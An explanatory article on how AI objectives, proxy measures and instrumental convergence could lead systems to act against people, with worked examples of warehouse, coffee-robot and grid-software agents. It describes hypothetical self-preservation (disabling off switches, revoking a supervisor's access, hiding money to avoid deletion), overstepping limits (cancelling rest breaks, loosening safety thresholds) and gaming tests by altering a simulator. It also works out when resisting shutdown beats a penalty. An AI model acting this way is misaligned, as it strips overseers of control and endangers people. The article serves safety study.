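# Could an AI given a goal such as survival come to treat humans as a threat? Goal specification and the danger of proxy objectives

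## What it means to give an AI a goal

The objective of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the outcome that its designers, training or instructions steer its choices towards. A chess program's objective is checkmate, and the objective of a delivery company's route planner is short routes. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how such systems could cause harm, have long asked whether an objective could lead a system to act against people. Someone might make survival the system's objective, or survival might help the system achieve a different objective. The number that the system maximises might also leave out something people care about, in which case the system could do damage for reasons unrelated to its own survival.

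The argument that an AI could come to treat humans as a threat does not require it to have desires or resentments. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses the chess computer Deep Blue to explain what "aiming" means. Deep Blue aims for checkmate only in the sense that it calculates where each available move could lead and favours the moves that fit into a plan ending in checkmate. Karnofsky then imagines an assistant with a web browser and limited access to its user's bank account, which is asked to find a great television at a great price. It chooses its actions in the same way, but its available moves include emailing strangers and writing code, and lying to the seller could be a good move.

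### Three ways of setting an objective

A warehouse might use a software agent to decide which orders the staff pick, which conveyors run and when the lorries leave. Its owners might score the agent on parcels shipped per day.

Their engineers can write that score by hand, as a reward function, which returns a number after each step. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, then adjusts the agent so that its choices earn as much total reward as possible. The total usually counts later rewards for a little less:

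$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the parcel count on day $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Similarly, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a system that plans picks the plan with the highest expected number.

Formulas work badly for qualities that people can recognise but cannot spell out, such as a sensible schedule or a helpful answer. Developers then train a second model, a reward model, to predict human judgements. The warehouse managers might look at schedules two at a time and mark the better one, and the reward model would learn to give each schedule a score $s$ such that

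$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split among the judges, and a 2-point lead for $A$ predicts that about 88% of them will prefer it. The developers then train the agent to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for straying far from its starting behaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two substitutes for the human judges: another AI model that compares the outputs, or an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests, that passes or fails each one.

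Formulas and graders shape the agent during training. They may not run at all afterwards, but the agent keeps the dispositions they reinforced.

The owners could also skip the training and give a general-purpose language model the instruction "Maximise the number of parcels shipped today." Although this states the goal in plain words, it is in one respect the least direct method, because the model already has dispositions.

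*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an explanation of where those dispositions come from. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict how documents continue, and to predict a story well it has to represent what the characters want. In post-training, developers reinforce the responses they prefer in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", which refines the Assistant character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at the AI company Anthropic, are unsure how complete this explanation is. If it is roughly right, a prompt adds text without changing the model's parameters, and the model computes what the Assistant would do next given that text.

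Developers also train models to rank instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, puts rules that nobody can override first, followed by rules that only OpenAI can set, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and defaults that context can displace. An order to maximise parcels therefore sits in the middle of the hierarchy, and the model should drop it where it conflicts with anything higher. The model should also follow the purpose of an order as well as its wording, since a user who asks it to clean up a desktop does not want it to delete every file. Another rule forbids a model to take on goals beyond those its instructions entail, such as self-preservation, evading shutdown or earning revenue for OpenAI. A model may consider these things strictly as a means of following the hierarchy. OpenAI says its production models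 do not yet fully match the document.

How a chatbot responds to the prompt "your only goal is to survive" depends on how training taught it to treat such a sentence, so typing the prompt does not make survival its only goal. Two models with different training may respond to the same words in opposite ways. A prompt that doesn't mention survival can also trigger self-protective behaviour that a model learned in training.

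### What the owners want and what the agent counts

The warehouse owners want customers to get the goods they ordered, undamaged and on time, without injuries to staff or excessive spending on packaging. That is the intended objective, and probably nobody has written it down in full. The owners use parcels shipped per day as the proxy objective because they can measure it and it usually rises when the warehouse is running well. But an agent can also raise it by splitting a five-item order into five parcels, leaving heavy orders until last, or shipping boxes before anyone has checked their contents.

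Wang and colleagues define the gap formally. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true value of an output $y$ in a situation $x$, and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ the score used in training. The score is misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs in the order of their true value. A score that was always half the true value would do no harm, since the better schedule would still score higher. The parcel count is misspecified because it ranks a schedule that ships 11,000 parcels, 2,000 of them to wrong addresses, above one that ships 10,000 correctly.

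A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because doing so helps achieve a final goal. If the parcel count is the agent's final goal, maintaining the conveyor belts is an instrumental goal, and the agent would stop maintaining them once the company had replaced them with robots.

It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it pursues a goal for its own sake or as a means to something else. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door to its target, and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the key still influenced the agent's behaviour. The agent had apparently not been fetching the key purely as a means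 of reaching its target, although it had looked that way.

### When the agent learns a different goal

Even if the engineers repair the score so that it counts only correct, undamaged, punctual deliveries, the agent can still learn the wrong goal. In the simulator where it trained, every lorry left from the east dock, so getting goods to the east dock quickly earned the same rewards as getting customers their orders. When the company later opens a west dock for half its customers, the agent keeps taking their orders to the east dock as efficiently as before. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matched the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations.

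In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues add that the system must still be capable of what its designers intended, so an agent that merely jams both docks does not count. Their definition does not require an inner desire, or even an inner representation of a goal. They infer the goal from behaviour, by asking which task the system performs well in the new setting. The distinction between a wrong goal and incompetence matters in practice. The reasoning in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) implies that a better internal model of how the warehouse works would cure an agent's clumsiness, but could make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then misbehave in situations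 unlike those it met there.

In an experiment relevant to survival, Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples while monsters chased it. It gained a point for each apple and lost a point each time it collided with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed a monster on contact but earned no reward in themselves. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, with monsters present for nearly all of that time. When the researchers let the agent run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which gave them experience without monsters, did not make this mistake.

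Shields had only ever been useful as protection, but the first agent behaved as though protection were worth having whether or not it was needed. A grid world is a simple environment, and nothing in it corresponds to an off switch. Still, a system trained in conditions where it always benefited from staying in operation could plausibly end up pursuing continued operation for its own sake.

### Four routes to behaviour against people

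Survival may be the system's final goal. For instance, the warehouse owners could score the agent on its own uptime. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect that some people might deliberately give an AI a goal of self-preservation, either because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity or because they want to interact with something more human-like. Training could also produce such a goal by accident, as the shields suggest.

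Survival may instead be useful for another goal. An agent that maximises the sum $G$ adds nothing to it on any day after being shut down. If the agent can foresee a shutdown and prevent it, doing so raises $G$, even if nobody mentioned survival when specifying the goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful, including survival.

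A third possibility is that a harmful action serves the proxy objective best. The agent can raise the parcel count by scheduling the pickers without rest breaks or sending forklifts down the aisles where people walk, and its own survival plays no part in the calculation. Bengio and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that is meant to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases and could bring it to zero by eliminating all life. Such cases are examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target.

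Lastly, a language model may reproduce behaviour that it learned from human writing, which is full of people and characters who protect themselves, deceive and disobey. Bengio and colleagues warn that a prompt can unintentionally evoke one of them. In a small demonstration, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, how it differed from other assistants. They wrote the start of its reply, a private thought about a secret goal that it must not reveal. The model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from depictions of AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded any such goal, and think it likely that the model drew on AI characters in its training text. Similarly, a warehouse agent built on a language model might read an email about its replacement and act as a machine in a novel would, without calculating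 how being replaced would affect its work with parcels.

These routes can look alike from the outside. An agent that disables its off switch may do so because its score rewards uptime, because a shutdown would reduce the number of parcels it handles, or because it is imitating robots in fiction. Removing uptime from the score would help only in the first case.

### What counts as treating humans as a threat

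A system treats humans as a threat when it chooses actions because they reduce people's power to interfere with its objective. Suppose a supervisor pauses the schedule on Monday for a safety inspection, so 400 fewer parcels are delivered, and on Tuesday the agent revokes her access so that she cannot do it again. The agent is treating her as a threat, whatever is going on inside it. The definition also covers much larger acts. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, writes of AI systems that might kill people or merely contain them, so that they could not get in the way. Bengio and colleagues reason, without assuming malice, that a system with a strong goal of self-preservation might first end its dependence on humans and then make sure nobody could disable it.

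Hostility is different because a hostile system aims to do harm, and it would go on harming people who had no power to interfere. An indifferent system does harm because its objective gives that harm no weight. The agent that cancels rest breaks would cancel them whether or not the pickers could object. Indifference can do just as much damage as hostility, and it can lead an agent to treat people as a threat. Once the supervisor starts restoring the breaks, she stands in the way of the agent's parcel count. By contrast, an agent that runs the warehouse so well that nobody wants to stop it has removed people's reasons for interfering but not their power to do so.

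There are three competing views of where the danger lies. The first is that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to survive, and therefore to keep people from switching it off. The second is that the danger comes from flawed measures of what people want, which a powerful system can push to harmful extremes whether or not survival matters for its objective. The third is that machines will not seek survival unless people build that drive into them.

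## The view that almost any goal gives a reason to survive

The first of these views grew out of a thought experiment about a robot whose only objective is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. When people worry about safety, the robot's builder tells them he can always unplug it. But the robot can't win games while unplugged, so if it chooses its actions by how many wins they lead to, it will rank any plan that lets him reach the plug below a plan that stops him.

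Steve Omohundro, the AI researcher who devised the robot, thinks the point applies far beyond chess. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he says that his nine-year-old nephew follows the logic easily, but that very smart people still argue vociferously against it.

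Instead of chess, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the example of a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he argues that the robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. This self-preservation follows from the task, and Russell stresses that it is neither innate nor something people put there.

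*Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a robot that has to cross a road to make a delivery. Even without a survival instinct, the robot will not drive under a truck, because it can't make the delivery if it is smashed. The example shows why this tendency would be hard to remove, because the owner wants the robot to plan around the truck, and the same planning could lead it to avoid being switched off.

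The argument still has prominent defenders, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI. In 2026, the writer of Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* asked him whether Claude, Anthropic's model, has a survival instinct. Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Even if nobody gives it the goal of surviving, he said, "it will derive this goal."

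The philosopher Nick Bostrom words the claim most carefully. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for many possible final goals and in many situations. His instrumental convergence thesis is that several such values exist and are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom's "likely" and "many" are weaker than Hinton's "any" and "will". Bostrom is even more cautious about self-preservation. He says that under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents would care about their survival "instrumentally to some degree", which means an agent could care somewhat about surviving and still not interfere with its off switch.

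### The premises

The informal argument has six premises:

1. The system chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its objective.
2. The objective depends on events after the moment when someone might switch the system off.
3. The system expects the objective to fare worse if it is off than if it is running.
4. The system can foresee a shutdown and has some way of making one less likely.
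5. By the standard of the objective, using that method costs less than it gains.
6. Premises 2, 3 and 5 hold for most of the objectives that a capable system might have.

A system that satisfies the first five will act to avoid shutdown. The sixth extends the conclusion from one robot to almost any goal.

Omohundro's defence of premise 1 comes from economics. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his 2008 conference presentation, he imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles for ever, burning fuel without becoming better off by their own standards. Markets and natural selection tend to remove inconsistencies like this when competitors are already profiting from them. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove the rest too, unless doing so took too many resources. In the limit,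 it would behave like an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Bostrom accepts only part of this. A clever bookmaker can offer an agent with inconsistent beliefs a set of bets that each look good but together lose money. But an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by staying inconsistent and saves some effort. Bostrom's own argument assumes only that the agent is good at finding means to its ends, but this is still an assumption about how the system works inside. A language model that imitates a character from its training text may protect itself without satisfying premise 1, or may satisfy it on one task and not on the next.

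Intelligence matters most for premise 4. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, other things being equal, and Hinton sets the same condition with the phrase "sufficiently intelligent". A thermostat fails premise 4 because it cannot represent its own removal from the wall, but a system that reads its owners' email might learn when it will be replaced.

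Omohundro leaves room for a remedy in premise 5. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he argues that the chess robot would become a killer if it expected the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, because nothing in its utility function gives murder a negative weight. The obvious response is to add that weight, and he recommends building systems with cooperative goals, backed by laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths. "Almost any goal" therefore means almost any goal without such additions.

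### What has to survive

Deleting a chess program does not set back its goal if an identical copy will take over its games, so premise 3 fails. Bostrom argues that, for software that can duplicate itself or change bodies, preserving one particular machine may not matter much. Preserving the goal matters more, because an agent is more likely to promote its present final goals later if it still has them. This gives it a reason to prevent anyone from changing them.

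Retraining can therefore threaten the objective as much as an off switch does. Omohundro's chess robot would resist an engineer who tried to make it value checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. It might accept the change if the alternative were being scrapped, because it would still play some chess. Omohundro also doubts that having copies would make a system indifferent to its own survival, because it would usually be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.

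### What disabling the switch is worth

Suppose an agent earns one unit of its objective on each of $N$ working days. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off at the outset, in which case it earns nothing. It can rule this out by disabling the switch, which takes two days of work. The expected values are

$$\text{leave the switch alone: } 0.9N \qquad\qquad \text{disable it: } N-2$$

For a 100-day job, leaving the switch alone is worth 90 and disabling it is worth 98. For a 5-day job, leaving it alone is worth 4.5 and disabling it is worth 3, so the agent does better to leave it alone. For a job of $N$ days, the two options are equal when $0.9N = N-2$, which gives $N = 20$.

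Now add a term to the objective that subtracts 10 units for disobeying.

| Days of work | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Disable it, with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 3 | −7 |
| 20 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| 100 | 90 | 98 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 998 | 988 |

The 100-day agent now complies, since complying yields 90 units and resisting yields 88. It still has a reason to avoid shutdown, worth 10 units, but its reason not to resist is worth 12. The argument from instrumental convergence establishes the reason to avoid shutdown. Whether a system acts on that reason depends on the strength of the opposing one, which varies with how the system was built and what its surroundings allow.

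A fixed penalty stops working once the job is long enough, as the last row shows. With a chance $p$ of shutdown, a cost $c$ of preventing it and a penalty $k$, the agent disables the switch whenever

$$pN > c + k$$

For the figures above, that happens when the job lasts more than 120 days. It also happens if people become more likely to use the switch. If the chance of shutdown rises from 10% to 50%, leaving the switch alone on a 100-day job is worth only 50, against 88 for disabling it and accepting the penalty. Similarly, in *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think the risk of imminent shutdown or rewriting might push a young AI into acting prematurely.

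The penalty must also cover every way of getting the same result. Omohundro doubts that simple prohibitions would work. He suggests that a system with a revulsion against changing its own code might build a separate agent to do the computations it could not do itself. Similarly, an agent penalized for touching the off switch might still persuade the engineer to go home early.

Russell uses an even simpler model in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a transcript of a public exchange. The agent earns reward only by fetching coffee, a human has some chance of switching it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Pressing the button carries no penalty, so $c$ and $k$ are both zero and any chance of shutdown makes pressing it optimal. Russell calls this "a simple mathematical observation", and it is correct for the model. The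 neuroscientist Tony Zador replied that a real robot that attacked people would face a considerable risk of retaliation, which amounts to saying that $c$ is large in the inequality. Russell answered that he had only claimed optimality in the model as he had defined it, and that the model shows dangerous behaviour arising without any built-in emotion or will to dominate. The model shows that such a reason can exist but not how often it would prevail, so both can be right.

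The example also assumes that the 10% chance of shutdown is the same whether the agent is working well or badly. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to serve a person's interests but is unsure what they are. If the person chooses well, her reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot's plan is bad for her, so the robot serves its own objective better by letting her press it. Premise 3 then fails in exactly the cases where she would use the switch. Omohundro's chess robot has no such uncertainty, because its objective is the number of wins, whatever anyone thinks of them.

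### Jobs that end

In the same public exchange, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, objected that the coffee robot's interest in survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee, after which anyone can turn it off. The 5-day agent supports his objection, and its interest in survival is too weak to act on even during the job. Much of what people ask software to do takes less than five days.

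Bostrom had anticipated a difficulty with such limited goals. Imagine an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be completely certain that there are 32 or that each meets the specification. It could keep counting and testing them, and acquire more resources for further tests. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent maximises expected utility and has nothing better to do, even a tiny gain is reason enough to continue.

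Bostrom's example depends on the agent incurring no penalty for further checks. If the objective subtracts a little for each hour the agent keeps running, the penalty soon exceeds the benefit of another count, and the agent stops. LeCun's reply can therefore be relied on only if the designers have given the agent a reason to stop as well as a small target.

Conversely, a job without an end date need not create an overwhelming reason to survive. Developers often discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$, as in the warehouse agent's total. One unit a day for ever then adds up to

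$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ the total is 100, and disabling the switch is worth about 98, compared with 90 for leaving it alone, just as for the 100-day agent. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the total is 20, and the two options are worth almost the same. A developer who chose $\gamma$ to make training run smoothly would also change how much the agent gains by resisting shutdown.

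### When survival is the final goal

An agent that values only its own continued operation has no job to complete. If it faces a 1% chance of shutdown every day, its expected life is $1/0.01 = 100$ days. Halving the daily risk doubles its expected life to 200 days. Halving the risk again adds 200 days, and the next halving adds 400. The 100-day worker, by comparison, could gain at most 10 units by eliminating its risk of shutdown.

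As long as people can still switch the survival agent off, it always gains something by reducing their ability to do so. The first halving of that ability is worth 100 days of life to the agent, so a penalty equivalent to 10 days would not deter it.

The gain can still be too small or too risky to act on. If trying to halve the risk might provoke immediate shutdown, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below one half. Above one half, the agent's expected life falls below the original 100 days. Discounting also weakens the incentive. With $\gamma = 0.95$, halving the daily risk raises the discounted value of the agent's future only from about 16.8 days to 18.3, so the agent would have little reason to give up much for it.

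The same calculation applies to an agent that ships parcels with no end date and no discounting, because it earns its unit only on days when it is running. But the two agents' incentives can differ if the owners offer a replacement that ships twice as many parcels. If the parcel agent's objective counts parcels shipped by any system, it has a reason to step aside, because the replacement serves that objective better. It has no such reason if only the parcels it ships itself count. The survival agent loses everything it values by being replaced, however good its successor is, so a promise that the work will continue gives it no reason to cooperate.

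### Who would build a system to survive

The argument from instrumental convergence does not depend on anyone choosing survival as a goal. Someone might do so anyway, as Bengio and colleagues expect, but most customers would have little use for a system with that goal. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, describes a robot that loses skills it doesn't use but can overheat when it uses them. It would have to keep its temperature and energy within bounds to keep working, so it might respond to a request by asking whether the job could wait until tomorrow. Di Paolo used to tell his students that an autonomous robot would probably refuse to go to Mars, and ask whether they really wanted one.

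A limited form of self-preservation is easier to justify. The owner of an expensive robot wants it to recharge before its battery runs out and to stay away from stairs. Robert Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that properly engineered self-preservation need not endanger people. The arithmetic above suggests that, for this to hold, the robot's objective would have to give less weight to avoiding damage than to obeying a person who wants to switch it off, however long the robot might otherwise run.

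Commercial pressure could lead AI agents to treat survival as more than a means to another goal, even if no one asked for this. A company might make each of its software agents pay its own server bill and delete any agent that runs out of money. An agent built to maximise earnings would treat staying solvent as a means to that end. But if the company kept copying the agents that had lasted longest, with small variations, it would be selecting for survival itself. Some agents might last because they did good work, and others because they hid money or made themselves hard to delete. After enough rounds, the company could have agents that act as though survival were their final goal.

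## The view that the danger is a flawed measure of what people want

Imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its owners score it on how few outages occur and whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because the software shuts equipment down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent can reduce them by loosening the thresholds. It can keep passing the tests by altering the simulator. These changes raise its score but also increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

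*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this example to show how the measure alone can cause harm. The agent is not trying to stay switched on, and it would loosen the thresholds even if nobody could switch it off. On this view, any system that maximises a proxy objective hard enough will sacrifice whatever the proxy omits.

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) treat the wish as an incomplete account of what he wanted. They argue that much AI research assumes better optimisation will produce more value for the user, and that this assumption is justified only if the objective is complete.

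### Goodhart's law

The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. People now usually quote a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that can produce this result.

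Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure equals the goal plus random error, so the candidates with the highest scores tend to be both good and lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. If the goal and the error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a candidate who scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. A selector can allow for this by expecting less of high scorers, but any inexact measure will still have this gap between score and quality.

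In extremal Goodhart, selecting for a proxy leads to conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so a damage forecast based on its readings that works in ordinary weather fails in a storm.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, so a reward model may learn to score long answers highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

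Adversarial Goodhart happens when someone exploits a measure for aims that differ from those of the people who set it. In a possibly untrue story, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. An AI system could be the adversary if it were capable enough to manipulate its own scorer.

The four mechanisms differ in how much harm they can do. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the case where the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the law is weak. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the law becomes strong, and among the options that score highest on the measure, higher scores go with lower values of the goal.

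For example, suppose a scoring program rates most warehouse schedules correctly but has a bug that gives full marks to one in a thousand, whatever it contains. A manager who takes the highest-scoring of 10 schedules will nearly always get a good one, but a manager who takes the highest-scoring of 10,000 will almost certainly get one affected by the bug, which will on average be no better than a schedule picked at random.

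Selecting on this measure can't do worse on average than not selecting at all, because the bug favours bad schedules no more than good ones. The same is true whenever the error is independent of quality. The manager can end up worse off on average only if the measure's errors favour bad schedules.

### Why mild selection helps and strong selection harms

In an appendix to his 2026 paper on training objectives, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans constructs a flawed measure of this kind. In his example, a model can answer a prompt in three ways, and a reward model scores each answer by combining its true quality with an irrelevant feature. One of the answers, C, happens to do very well on that feature.

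| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score looks reliable on the model's usual answers, where its correlation with true quality is about 0.88. Its only serious mistake is on an answer that a tester would rarely see.

Now let the model produce $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. C wins if it appears at all, which has probability $1-0.98^n$. B wins only if every answer is B, with probability $0.49^n$. A wins in all other cases. The expected quality is therefore

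$$0.4\,(1-0.98^n) + 0.9\,(0.98^n-0.49^n) + 0.6\,(0.49^n)$$

| Answers drawn | Chance of keeping C | Expected score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Picking the best of a few answers helps because it mostly replaces B with A. Quality peaks at four draws, has started to fall by ten, and from 19 onwards is lower than with no selection. The score rises throughout. Between 10 and 100 draws, it rises by little more than 0.01 while quality falls by 0.34, so a developer who watched only the score would see a small improvement.

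Gans uses a different form of selection, which gradually shifts the model's probabilities towards high-scoring answers. With enough selection pressure, it leads to the same result, in which the model gives answer C every time and quality falls to 0.4.

He chose the numbers to produce this result. If C scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, A would have the highest score and stronger selection would bring quality up towards 0.9. The example shows that a proxy can correlate well with quality and still do harm under strong selection, but it doesn't show how often real proxies behave this way.

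### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more general reason to expect trouble. In their model, a person wants more of each of $L$ attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only $J < L$ of them. All the attributes are subject to a shared limit, so beyond a certain point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort and money, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only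 revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of the four can go below zero.

| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers gain at first because they started with too little revenue and engagement. But the system continues past the midpoint, because as long as any diversity or well-being remains, it can sacrifice some and use the freed attention to raise its score. This proves the first theorem, that if the system settles anywhere, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

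That need not be a disaster. Here the designers end up with 14.1 instead of 16, and with a different starting point they could have come out ahead. The second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. For any level of true value, however low, the system will eventually push the world below it if

- no attribute can change without limit while the world stays both feasible and above that level, and
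- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns help to satisfy the first condition. Each extra unit of revenue is worth less to the designers or requires giving up more of other things, so the trade eventually stops being worthwhile. When both conditions hold, choosing a different set of $J$ attributes or a different optimisation method does not prevent the loss.

The harm therefore depends heavily on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Content diversity can fall only so far, and people could recover from losing it. If the omitted attribute is the safety of everyone near a chemical plant, the worst case is much more harmful.

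The theorem also assumes that the omitted attributes never help the proxy, but in a real warehouse they often do. An agent that counts parcels has a reason to keep the pickers healthy, because sick pickers ship fewer parcels. That reason applies only while protecting their health increases total shipments, and it disappears if robots take over the picking. Many things people value have this kind of partial protection. An agent that needed people's labour would not let their welfare fall to its minimum, but it might let it fall a long way.

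Finally, the theorem describes a system that pushes its score to the limit. A recommender that stopped at the midpoint in the table would have greatly benefited its designers.

### Measures that stay safe under any pressure

Some measures would be safe however strongly a system optimised them. Wang and colleagues note that *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats reward hacking as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy lowers the expected true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if this can never happen, meaning that any change in behaviour that raises the expected proxy reward leaves the expected true reward the same or higher.

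A proxy can rank every option correctly and still lead an agent to a worse choice when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three schedules have true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. An agent that tosses a coin between the best and the worst has an expected score and an expected true value of 0.65. If it switches to the middle schedule, its score rises to 0.8 but the true value falls to 0.6, because the proxy overstates how close the middle schedule is to the best.

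A similar switch exists for almost any proxy whose spacing differs from that of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the agent may randomise among all its possible behaviours, two reward functions that order those behaviours differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning it rates all behaviour the same. Apart from that useless case, the designer would need a proxy that already ranks every mixture of behaviours as the true reward does. Useful unhackable proxies exist if the agent has only a finite list of behaviours to choose from. In the example, a proxy that put the schedules in the correct order would be enough if the agent had to commit to one of them.

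A hackable proxy need not lead to harm. A proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the score and lower the true value, but the agent may never make that change. In this example, an agent that maximised the score would pick the best schedule. A designer who can't have an unhackable proxy still needs to know which behaviour the agent will settle on.

### How much a designer would have to specify

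Marklund and colleagues try to answer that question for very capable agents. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, which they call consequentialist. The alternative is to judge the agent's actions directly, for example by training it to imitate what people do. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but they also leave the agent free to use methods nobody would have approved.

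Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective will rearrange the world to suit that objective, and people may not recognise the result. The paper sets a safety threshold between the values of these two outcomes and counts any result below it as a catastrophe.

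Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's preferences that an objective must contain if a highly capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; \frac{D}{p}$$

Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and $p$ is the highest of these chances. $D$ grows with the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome from all the possible ones. Dividing by $p$ reflects the need for fallbacks, because the designer doesn't know in advance which safe outcomes will be achievable. The objective therefore has to identify enough of them for at least one to be achievable.

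For the grid's coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and test logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list of fallbacks might include millions or billions of outcomes, which is more information than any designer could supply.

The bound is not always so large. If $V$ is the safety threshold and $\varepsilon$ is roughly the value that comes from maximising an arbitrary objective, then

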